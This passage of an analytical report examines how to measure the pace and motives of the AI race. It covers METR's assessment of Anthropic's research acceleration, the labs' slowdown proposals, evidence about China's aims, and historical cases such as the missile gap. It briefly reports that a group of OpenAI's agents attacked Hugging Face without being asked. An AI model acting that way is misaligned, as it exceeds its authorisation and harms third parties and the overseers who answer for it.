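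Asking staff is easier but less reliable. Anthropic's employees estimated in a survey that Mythos made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. According to the essay, that is very unlikely.

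In a randomised trial by METR (2025), experienced software developers felt faster when using the AI tools of early 2025 but took 19 percent longer. The tools have improved a lot since, but the trial still shows how wrong people can be about their own speed.

METR also criticised a survey of 16 employees that Anthropic had used as evidence of safety. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied mainly on this survey because Anthropic's other tests had become too easy to be informative, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer choices and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including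 its own tests. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could fully automate it.

Trials have the opposite problem and can underestimate how much AI helps. When METR (2026) repeated its experiment, developers tended to leave out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they might have had to do them without it. The keenest users of AI were also likely to be missing from the experiment. METR therefore thought its new estimate was probably a lower bound. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made the problem worse.

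*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking many measures together because each fails differently. It argues that benchmarks are not enough, since most cover software engineering and reveal little about how well AI chooses research ideas or fits into a real company's work. Six of the paper's metrics relate directly to pace, and each can go wrong in an obvious way.

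| What to record | What it would show | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Real projects are messier than tests |
| Trials with and without AI | Speed-up on particular tasks | Staff hold back the tasks where AI helps most |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has taken over | Time saved on coding may go into checking AI's code |
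| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing staff | Hiring also depends on revenue |
| Uses of computing power | Resources going into new models | Companies may define "research" differently |
| Share of research spending that goes on capital, such as chips, instead of staff | Shift from human to machine work | Chip prices and salaries change too |

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures in confidence and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. Publishing only totals would suit a government that wants to avoid making the race closer, because companies could see how fast AI is advancing but not how far ahead or behind they are. A research team would also need access to the confidential figures to determine who is ahead.

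In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three measurements and published its first figures for them. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff can oversee and stop what AI agents do on its systems, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down, and plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor them from inside the company. The share of research done by AI doesn't measure how fast research is moving, because AI could do nine tasks in ten while the tenth still limited the pace.

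A company could also measure the share of assigned research tasks that its AI agents complete without help. If that share rose from a quarter to a half in six months, it wouldn't mean that the company's research had become twice as fast, because staff choose which tasks to assign. The rise would understate the agents' improvement if staff gave them harder tasks as they got better, and overstate it if staff learned what agents are good at and stopped assigning them anything else. Giving every new model the same fixed set of tasks would separate improvement in the agents from changes in what staff assign.

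### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement of a company's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) notes that METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations. Anthropic did, however, give METR free use of its models.

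METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's models were also nearing the maximum score on many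 of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

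The 80 percent figure means AI R&D acceleration is lower than the headline speed-up. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without that contribution would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. At the same 80 percent share, a total speed-up of 1.3 implies a factor of about 1.2 for AI, and a speed-up of 3 implies about 2.1. These factors exclude the help AI was already giving in the earlier period.

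Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and according to METR, it said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It removed important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

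Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR disclosed two reasons for caution. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic gave METR a more precise estimate than it gave the public, which shows why access matters. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Anthropic's public statement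 was literally true, but a reader could have taken it to mean a much smaller speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR was also going to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The split is one of the three things Anthropic had proposed to measure in September, and for now the public has only the company's own account of it.

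The assessment's implications for the race depend on whether other companies have also sped up. If every developer doubled its pace from 14 to 28 points a year, the ranking would stay the same, but a gap of 5 points would shrink from 4.3 months to 2.1. Governments would have half as long to respond to each advance. If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace, it would gain an extra 14 points a year on its rivals. OpenAI caught up with Anthropic in November, which suggests that Anthropic is not the only company that has sped up, but only a similar assessment inside OpenAI could show how much of OpenAI's progress comes from AI. A team studying competition between states would also need an assessment inside a leading Chinese company.

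### Where OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing data on how fast their models were improving. They still disagreed on how to measure that speed and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026).

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure of capability for the industry, according to InfoQ's Chinese-language report *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. As the model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, before seeing it. If the probabilities it gives to the words that actually come next have a geometric mean of one in eight, its perplexity is 8.

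Perplexity has two advantages over benchmarks. It has no pass mark for models to reach, so it keeps distinguishing between them as they improve, and an auditor can calculate it on secret text. But companies split text into pieces differently, so they would need to agree on a common unit, such as a character, as well as on the text. A bigger problem is that after models have learned to predict text, they are trained to reason and act, and much recent progress comes from this later training. It can make a model far more useful without improving its predictions.

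Anthropic instead proposes to measure the development process by tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee it and where the computing power goes. A developer could therefore exceed a limit set on one of the two companies' scales but not the other. For example, if a new model predicted text only slightly better but took over most of a laboratory's research, perplexity would barely change, while the share of research done by AI would jump.

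The companies' proposals for slowing down also take different forms. On 30 November Amodei proposed a compulsory waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days but extendable by a regulator, during which no developer could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic began with a voluntary trial in which it waits 14 days after it finishes training each model that advances the frontier. It separately delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks. InfoQ reports that OpenAI responded within hours with two safety principles for the whole industry. Amodei's rule specifies how long developers must wait, but someone still has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and that requires a measure that both companies accept.

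Such a wait would be hard to observe from outside. At 14 to 28 points a year, a company gains between half a point and one point on the Epoch index in 14 days. A 14-day wait would set it back by less than that, since its researchers could go on using older models. Even a 90-day wait would set it back by at most about 3.5 to 7 points, and Epoch's error range for a single model can be 7 points wide. Outsiders therefore could not tell from public scores whether a company had kept to the wait. An inspector would have to check the company's internal records to find out when its researchers first used the new model.

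## Measuring what the competitors want

An inspector can learn from internal records that a company waited before using a new model, but not why it waited. The reason affects whether the company will wait again when it has more to lose by waiting.

People who discuss motives often fail to distinguish what an actor says it wants, what it wants, what it believes about its rivals, and what it would do if those rivals stopped. Two American statements from September 2026 show why a team should separate them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the US Treasury's reason for not pausing, that "the Chinese won't pause". This is a belief about a rival, and it implies that the US might change its answer if China paused. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reported President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan is about the value of winning, and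 someone who believes it has a reason to keep going even if China stops.

Officials may also say one thing in public and another in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes reporters who spoke off the record with President Biden's senior officials and found that every conversation came back to beating China, whatever the officials said in public.

The most important of the four for choosing an intervention is what an actor would do if its rivals stopped, because this determines whether assurance can work. It is also the hardest to measure, because the rivals have not stopped and so no one can observe the actor's response.

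### Rival hypotheses and costly acts

A team should write down several explanations of an actor's behavior, and what each predicts, before reading the evidence. For a leading AI company, the list might look like this.

| Hypothesis | Conduct it predicts | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear: the company thinks haste is dangerous and would slow down if its rivals did | It supports rules that bind it as tightly as its rivals | It drops a safety commitment when a rival gains ground |
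| Advantage: it wants to protect its position in the market | It supports rules that it already meets and its rivals don't | It supports a rule that would cost it its lead |
| Lead first: it wants to get ahead and then spend its lead on safety | It hurries now and promises to pause later | It gives up ground early, before its lead is secure |
| The technology itself: it would build powerful AI even without rivals | It keeps its pace when rivals pause | It slows down as soon as they do |

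A company can have several of these motives, and its staff may disagree about them. The team is trying to find out which motive prevails when the motives conflict.

Next, the team collects statements and acts and sorts them with a codebook, a fixed set of written categories with examples. For each statement, a coder records the speaker, the date, the audience, which of the four things it concerns, and what the speaker stood to lose by making it. Two people should code everything separately. Their rate of agreement overstates their reliability because they will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Suppose the coders agree on 85 of 100 statements, and each puts 70 of them in one category and 30 in another. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent, so kappa is 0.27/0.42,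 or about 0.64. With a score that low, the team should clarify the categories and code the statements again.

Coders' opinions of the speaker can also bias their coding. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody can read Amodei's September essay neutrally, because people who trust him will see responsible leadership and people who don't will see salesmanship. Hiding the speaker's name helps with short passages, but most coders would recognise a famous essay. The team should therefore decide in advance how likely each kind of statement or act would be under each hypothesis.

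Dividing one of those likelihoods by another gives a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. Suppose a team is comparing only fear and advantage, and starts at even odds. It judges that a frightened company would publish an essay calling for a slowdown 90 percent of the time, and that a company seeking advantage would do so 75 percent of the time, since it gives up little by publishing one. The ratio is 90/75, or 1.2, which raises the probability of fear from 50 to only 55 percent.

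Suppose the company also delays a model even though the delay does it real harm. If a frightened company would do that 60 percent of the time and a company seeking advantage would do it 20 percent of the time, the ratio is 3. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 3.6 to 1 that the company is frightened, which is a probability of 78 percent.

That figure depends on how much a company would lose by delaying. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by waiting, so it would be more willing to delay even if it were only seeking advantage.

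| Chance that a company seeking advantage would delay | Likelihood ratio of the delay | Probability of fear, after essay and delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (costly) | 3 | 78% |
| 40% (fairly cheap) | 1.5 | 64% |
| 60% (free) | 1 | 55% |

Multiplying ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the motive. Someone who has published one such essay will probably publish more, whatever the motive, so the team should count ten similar essays as little more than one. Treating them as independent, with a ratio of 1.2 each, would give 86 percent, more than the essay and the costly delay combined.

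### Where to find evidence of motives

| Source | What it is good for | Main biases |
|---|---|---|
| Public essays | What leaders say they want, and how it changes | Leaders write them to persuade regulators, customers and recruits |
| Staff interviews | Arguments inside the company | Memory, loyalty and grudges |
| Staff surveys | What employees believe and would support | Some people don't answer, and most who do don't make the decisions |
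| Share-offering documents | Plans for spending and growth | Lawyers include every risk they can think of |
| Budgets and staffing | What a company gives up, and for what | Companies choose the labels, and a shortage can look like a preference |
| Emails disclosed in court | What leaders told each other at the time | The two sides' lawyers choose what to use, and the emails may be old |

The emails disclosed in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company he helped to found, are valuable because they were not written for the public. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. This is early evidence that Altman wanted to beat a particular rival. But he was also seeking Musk's support, and Musk already feared Google's lead,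 so Altman may have stressed the rivalry to persuade him.

Interviews can reveal disagreements that official statements leave out. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes the New Yorker's interview with Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI labs to prevent a catastrophic arms race. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. This is direct evidence about rivalry, but notes from the meeting would be better than one person's memory of an argument nine years earlier.

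Employees' motives can also differ from their company's. O'Callahan (2026) wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed the July statement because he agreed with it, and that he believed every signatory he knew was sincere. Another supporter of the statement argued in *We Should Slow Down* (2026) that market competition and the need to pay off debts were driving the two leading companies. Both could be right, since sincere people can work for a company driven by competition.

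Researchers could ask a company's staff directly what it would do if its rivals stopped. They would ask half the staff, chosen at random, to imagine that the company's main rival had paused for three months, and the other half to imagine that the rival was carrying on. Everyone would then say what the company should do and what they think it would do. Comparing the two groups would show how much a rival's restraint matters to the staff. Comparing the "should" and "would" answers would show how far the staff expect their leaders to agree with them.

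US law makes companies liable for misleading statements when they sell shares, so a specific spending plan in a share-offering document is better evidence than the same plan in a blog post. Forecasts are useful too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was projecting revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, about three times its annual rate in July 2026. A company with that forecast isn't planning a long halt, although it could be planning to develop new models more slowly while it sells the ones it has.

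### Amodei's case for slowing down

In the first of two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside every company, then agreeing limits among companies in democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company seeking advantage could easily propose a slowdown on those terms, so the essay alone is weak evidence of motive.

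Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. By that test, Altman looks more worried, since he announced on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Yet Karpf trusts Altman less. One apparent sacrifice is rarely enough to establish a motive, and a company may have several reasons to delay a share sale.

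EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) lists other ways a slowdown could help the leading companies, and a team can check some of them. A pause could excuse a plateau in performance, but METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up is strong evidence against a plateau. A voluntary slowdown could also delay stricter laws. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal law that would leave states free to go further in most areas. A company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for this, though its spending on lobbying would be better evidence. Limits on chip exports could hold back Chinese competitors, but someone who feared authoritarian governments would want them too, so Amodei's support for them does little to show which motive he has.

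Those who suspect that a slowdown serves the leader also assume that Anthropic was the leader. Its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year at the end of July, against just over $40 billion for OpenAI. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra nine days before Amodei's first essay. The Straits Times reported that users of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were soon spending more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. A sceptic could therefore suspect that Anthropic wanted a slowdown because it was losing ground. However, Amodei signed the July statement before Astra's release, which counts against that explanation.

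Some of Anthropic's conduct fits the advantage hypothesis better. A week after the essay, The Straits Times reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. This suggests that commercial pressure still influenced the company's timing, though Anthropic was also weighing the model's safety. Considering a new model was consistent with the essay, in which Amodei had said that pacing does not mean halting progress.

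Amodei's older statements are better evidence of sincerity than the essays, because the earliest were made before Amodei had an AI company to protect. Alexander shows that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and in 2017 was worried that an arms race would make companies neglect safety. These statements make it very likely that the fear is real, but they don't show what Amodei would give up because of it.

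In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This time there was also evidence from the company's actions. Anthropic delayed training for six weeks, mainly to protect its next model from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

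Amodei called the loss from the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At 14 to 28 points a year on the Epoch index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 to 3.2 points, and OpenAI had just caught up. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Better security also protects the company's most valuable property, and chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers or improve existing models.

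The rise in the share price doesn't prove that the delay cost the company nothing. Rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption may also have affected the price. A likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 2 seems reasonable for the delay, lower than the 3 in the example. Combined with the essay's 1.2, that puts the probability of fear at 64 to 71 percent. The staff moves could raise it, especially if the staff who moved are still doing safety work a year later, which an auditor could check from staffing records.

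Anthropic also acted before anything had gone wrong with the new model. OpenAI had paused training in the summer after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an incident that Altman said forced the company to stop, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that cared only about its reputation might well pause after a public failure, but it would have less reason to do so beforehand.

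These estimates compare fear only with advantage. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers a version of the lead-first hypothesis from the company's conduct. In this view, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then pause to use its lead for alignment research before continuing to superintelligence. This plan would explain both hurrying and delaying, so a delay is weak evidence against the hypothesis. CA23 doubts the plan would work, because Anthropic's lead is likely to be less than a month.

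Amodei denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company pressure others to copy them, but concedes that this works better for the company in front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to raise standards, and notes that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety only some of the time. If Anthropic does want to lead in order to gain influence, it would still have a reason to stay ahead of OpenAI even if China paused.

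The second essay also suggests what Anthropic would do if its rivals stopped. Amodei rejects a complete halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on a rival, so by his account Anthropic would probably keep building even if every rival stopped. Assurance about rivals might therefore persuade it to slow down but not to stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. A team should ask what evidence would convince the company of that, and keep a dated record of the answer.

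### What China wants

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race between America and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He says the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West, often from people who gain investment or lighter regulation from it, and that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. The promoters' interests are a good reason to discount what they say about China, but not evidence of what China wants.

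Others argue that superintelligence would be so valuable that China is bound to pursue it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that Beijing would recognize its importance and make an all-out effort. Some Chinese companies already have that ambition. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Zhipu's plan for a "fully self-training" model, from November 2026, is more recent and more specific. But both companies have products to sell and investors to impress, and their ambitions are not government policy.

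Much of the evidence about the Chinese government fits more than one hypothesis. The Bank of China has announced a trillion yuan of investment, about $140 billion, which could pay for AI in factories or for a drive towards superintelligence. China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which might protect a secret programme or just prevent ordinary leaks and arrests. The Communist Party journal's warning about an intelligence explosion shows that some people in the Party take the idea seriously, but the warning could equally be an argument for caution or for haste.

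Two pieces of evidence are more informative than speeches to foreigners. First, the government's AI+ plan, which local officials have to carry out, does not include AGI, although a secret programme would not appear there. Second, Chinese companies still give away powerful models, which a government determined to win a secret race would probably stop. But the companies also have a commercial reason to do this, since free models attract users to a developer that is behind.

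Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and warn the United States against provoking it into a race. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence about the government. The word "yet" matters because a government can spread AI through its economy while keeping the option to race later, and the early steps of spreading AI and of racing would look much the same.

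A lack of evidence for a sprint is more reassuring if a sprint would be easy to detect. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 percent probability that China has a secret programme. If foreign observers would notice such a programme 70 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 11 percent. If they would notice it only 20 percent of the time, the probability falls only to about 26 percent. Signs of a sprint include the government concentrating chips in one or two laboratories, a sudden end to the release of the best models, and researchers disappearing from conferences. A team could also look at how Chinese companies use any additional chips they obtain. If the companies use most of them to train larger models rather than serve customers, a chip shortage was probably holding back their ambitions.

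China's public support for cooperation is weak evidence of what it would do if America slowed down, because a country that is behind benefits when the leader waits. China would also give up little by taking part in the incident hotline that the White House has moved to set up with Beijing. Letting foreign inspectors into a major Chinese data centre would be much stronger evidence. American commitments can be judged the same way, by how much the United States would give up.

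### The Manhattan Project

*Against racing to AGI* recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The original project is a poor model for winning a race because the rival it was meant to beat had largely dropped out. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) presents its history as a warning, along with the history of the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in the late 1950s.

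In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission only months before. But in June 1942 Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, learned that a bomb would take years, and Germany did not attempt a full-scale programme. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project that summer.

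In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team examined captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one. The American bomb project continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for reasons of conscience once the German threat had gone.

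By then there were other reasons to continue the project. Its director, General Leslie Groves, testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy. Rotblat later recalled that colleagues who stayed most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason, while others hoped to shorten the war with Japan. A survey of the scientists' motives in 1942 would probably have found, accurately, that they were working because of Germany, but it would have failed to predict what they did once Germany was out of the race.

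*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any government project to build AGI put significant resources into finding out how much progress China has made, partly because Western observers have overestimated it in the past. Good intelligence may not be enough, because the papers from Strasbourg arrived eight months before the first test and changed almost nothing. A government or company that says it is hurrying because of a rival should therefore state in advance what discovery about that rival would make it slow down, and who would decide. If it refuses, that is some evidence that the rival is not its main reason for hurrying.

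## Measuring what the competitors know about each other

An actor that hurries because of a rival is responding to what it believes about the rival, and that belief may be wrong or out of date. A team can measure three things. *Belief error* is an actor's estimate of a rival minus the truth, so a positive error means the actor overestimated the rival. *Detection lag* is the time between a rival's advance and when the actor notices it, and *imitation lag* is the time between the advance and when the actor matches it.

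### Taking the measures

To measure belief error, a team needs estimates that people wrote down at the time, because people's memories of what they believed shift once they learn the truth. The team could ask a company's staff for sealed estimates every few months. Suppose the staff estimate that a rival's best internal model is two months behind their own, and an auditor later finds that it was six months behind. They overestimated the rival by four months. If they underestimate another rival by four months, their average error is zero although they were wrong both times, so the team should report the typical size of the errors as well as the average. It should also record who held each belief, because an analyst may be right while the person who sets the release date is wrong.

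Measuring detection lag requires the date of a rival's advance, taken from the rival's own records, and the date the actor noticed it. Actors often notice in stages, with a first report and then, perhaps much later, official acceptance, so both of those dates are worth recording. The same measure applies when a rival slows down, because an actor can't reciprocate a slowdown it hasn't noticed.

Because frontier scores rise in jumps, a team should report imitation lag as a range. In data from Epoch AI, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. The first American model to score at least that high was Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier and scored 153.5. But Kimi K2.6 was also the first open-weight model to match GPT-5, which was released more than eight months earlier and scored 150. The American frontier passed 151.6 between the releases of GPT-5 and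 Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag was between five and eight months. Counting back from the follower's model gives the lower figure, and counting forward from the leader's gives the higher one.

The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI put the average for open-weight models at four months in the first part of 2026, but its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, used its own tests and found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. An average that covers only the advances rivals have already matched will be too low, because it leaves out the ones taking longest to match.

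A competitor can match an advance without copying it. The United States put its first satellite into orbit less than four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. It could do so because it already had a satellite programme. A team that read the short lag as evidence of spying would have been wrong.

### The missile gap

The missile gap is a well-documented case of one state misjudging another. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and it launched Sputnik with the same type of rocket. Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the supposed gap was the difference between the number of missiles the United States planned to have and the number it expected the Soviet Union to have.

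The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives the successive estimates. The errors in the table are measured against an assumed true count of four Soviet ICBMs in 1961, the figure that the political scientists and economists Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in about mid-1961 | Belief error |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 | 496 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 136 to 196 |
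| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 6 to 21 |

The 1957 figure was for what the Soviet Union could have, and the 1960 figure was for what it probably would have. Only the 1960 figure is strictly a forecast, and it was 35 to 50 times too high.

American analysts were right about the Soviet ICBM itself, because they could monitor its test flights. In a draft briefing of February 1961, the CIA's Sherman Kent called their evidence about production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". They would have preferred to give no numbers, but military planners needed them, so they assumed that the Soviet Union would build roughly as many missiles as it could. Because they couldn't see most of the country, they did not treat the lack of visible launch sites as evidence that there were none. British analysts made more accurate forecasts from much the same raw intelligence, so the Americans' assumptions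 were at fault as well as their evidence. Similarly, outsiders who study an AI company can test its public models, but they have to guess how many copies are doing research inside the company.

Satellites corrected the error. The Corona spy satellite first flew successfully in August 1960. According to *Missile gap*, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy examined Corona photographs in January 1961 and found none of the large Soviet launchers. McNamara said in February that there was no evidence of a big Soviet effort. The official estimate did not fall until September, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates definitive proof to a satellite mission late that year.

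The CIA later concluded that sometime in 1958 the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better type. The United States therefore took about three years to discover that the Soviets were holding back. They did so for technical reasons, but deliberate restraint would have been just as hard to see.

Several people and institutions gained from the error. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and continued to do so after an intelligence briefing. Historians disagree about whether he knew better, but no briefing could have settled whether the gap existed, because proof came only in late 1961. The US Air Force, which would operate the new American missiles, often argued for higher estimates than the CIA's, while the Army often argued for lower ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained prestige by boasting that factories were turning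 out missiles "like sausages", which he later acknowledged was a bluff. According to the CIA's own account, its estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. That may be true, but the agency wrote the account for its director's possible use with a new administration, so it had a reason to play down its part.

The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager attribute this build-up to the mistaken belief. But more than 95 percent of those missiles entered service after the United States had learned the truth, so the belief cannot be the whole explanation. To find out how much it mattered, a team would compare when officials ordered the missiles with when the estimates were made. One overestimate also does not show that states usually overestimate their rivals, since Albert Wohlstetter later found that American forecasts of Soviet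 missiles had often been too low.

### When disclosure makes a race safer

If the United States and the Soviet Union had both published their missile numbers, the United States would have learned that it was well ahead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a formal model to work out when such openness reduces danger. The model extends *Racing to the Precipice* by adding luck.

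Two states race to build a dangerous technology. As before, each has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The payoffs are also the same and depend on enmity, e. A state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level, so taking more care makes it less likely to win.

In the earlier model the state with the higher performance always won. Here, the first state wins with probability

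exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where m is decisiveness. At m = 0 each state has an even chance whatever it does. As m rises, a small advantage in performance comes closer to guaranteeing a win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three cases as the earlier model: capabilities are unknown (even to the states that have them), private or public. The unknown case is always at least as safe as the private one, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know whether cutting corners would help. But real developers know a lot about their own systems, so a policymaker usually has to choose between the private and public cases.

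Disclosing capabilities can either raise or lower the chance of disaster. Suppose, for example, that enmity (e) is 0.5 and decisiveness is so high that the better performer always wins. When capabilities are private, a state with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e). A state with a capability of 0.9 therefore chooses 0.6, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is 40 percent.

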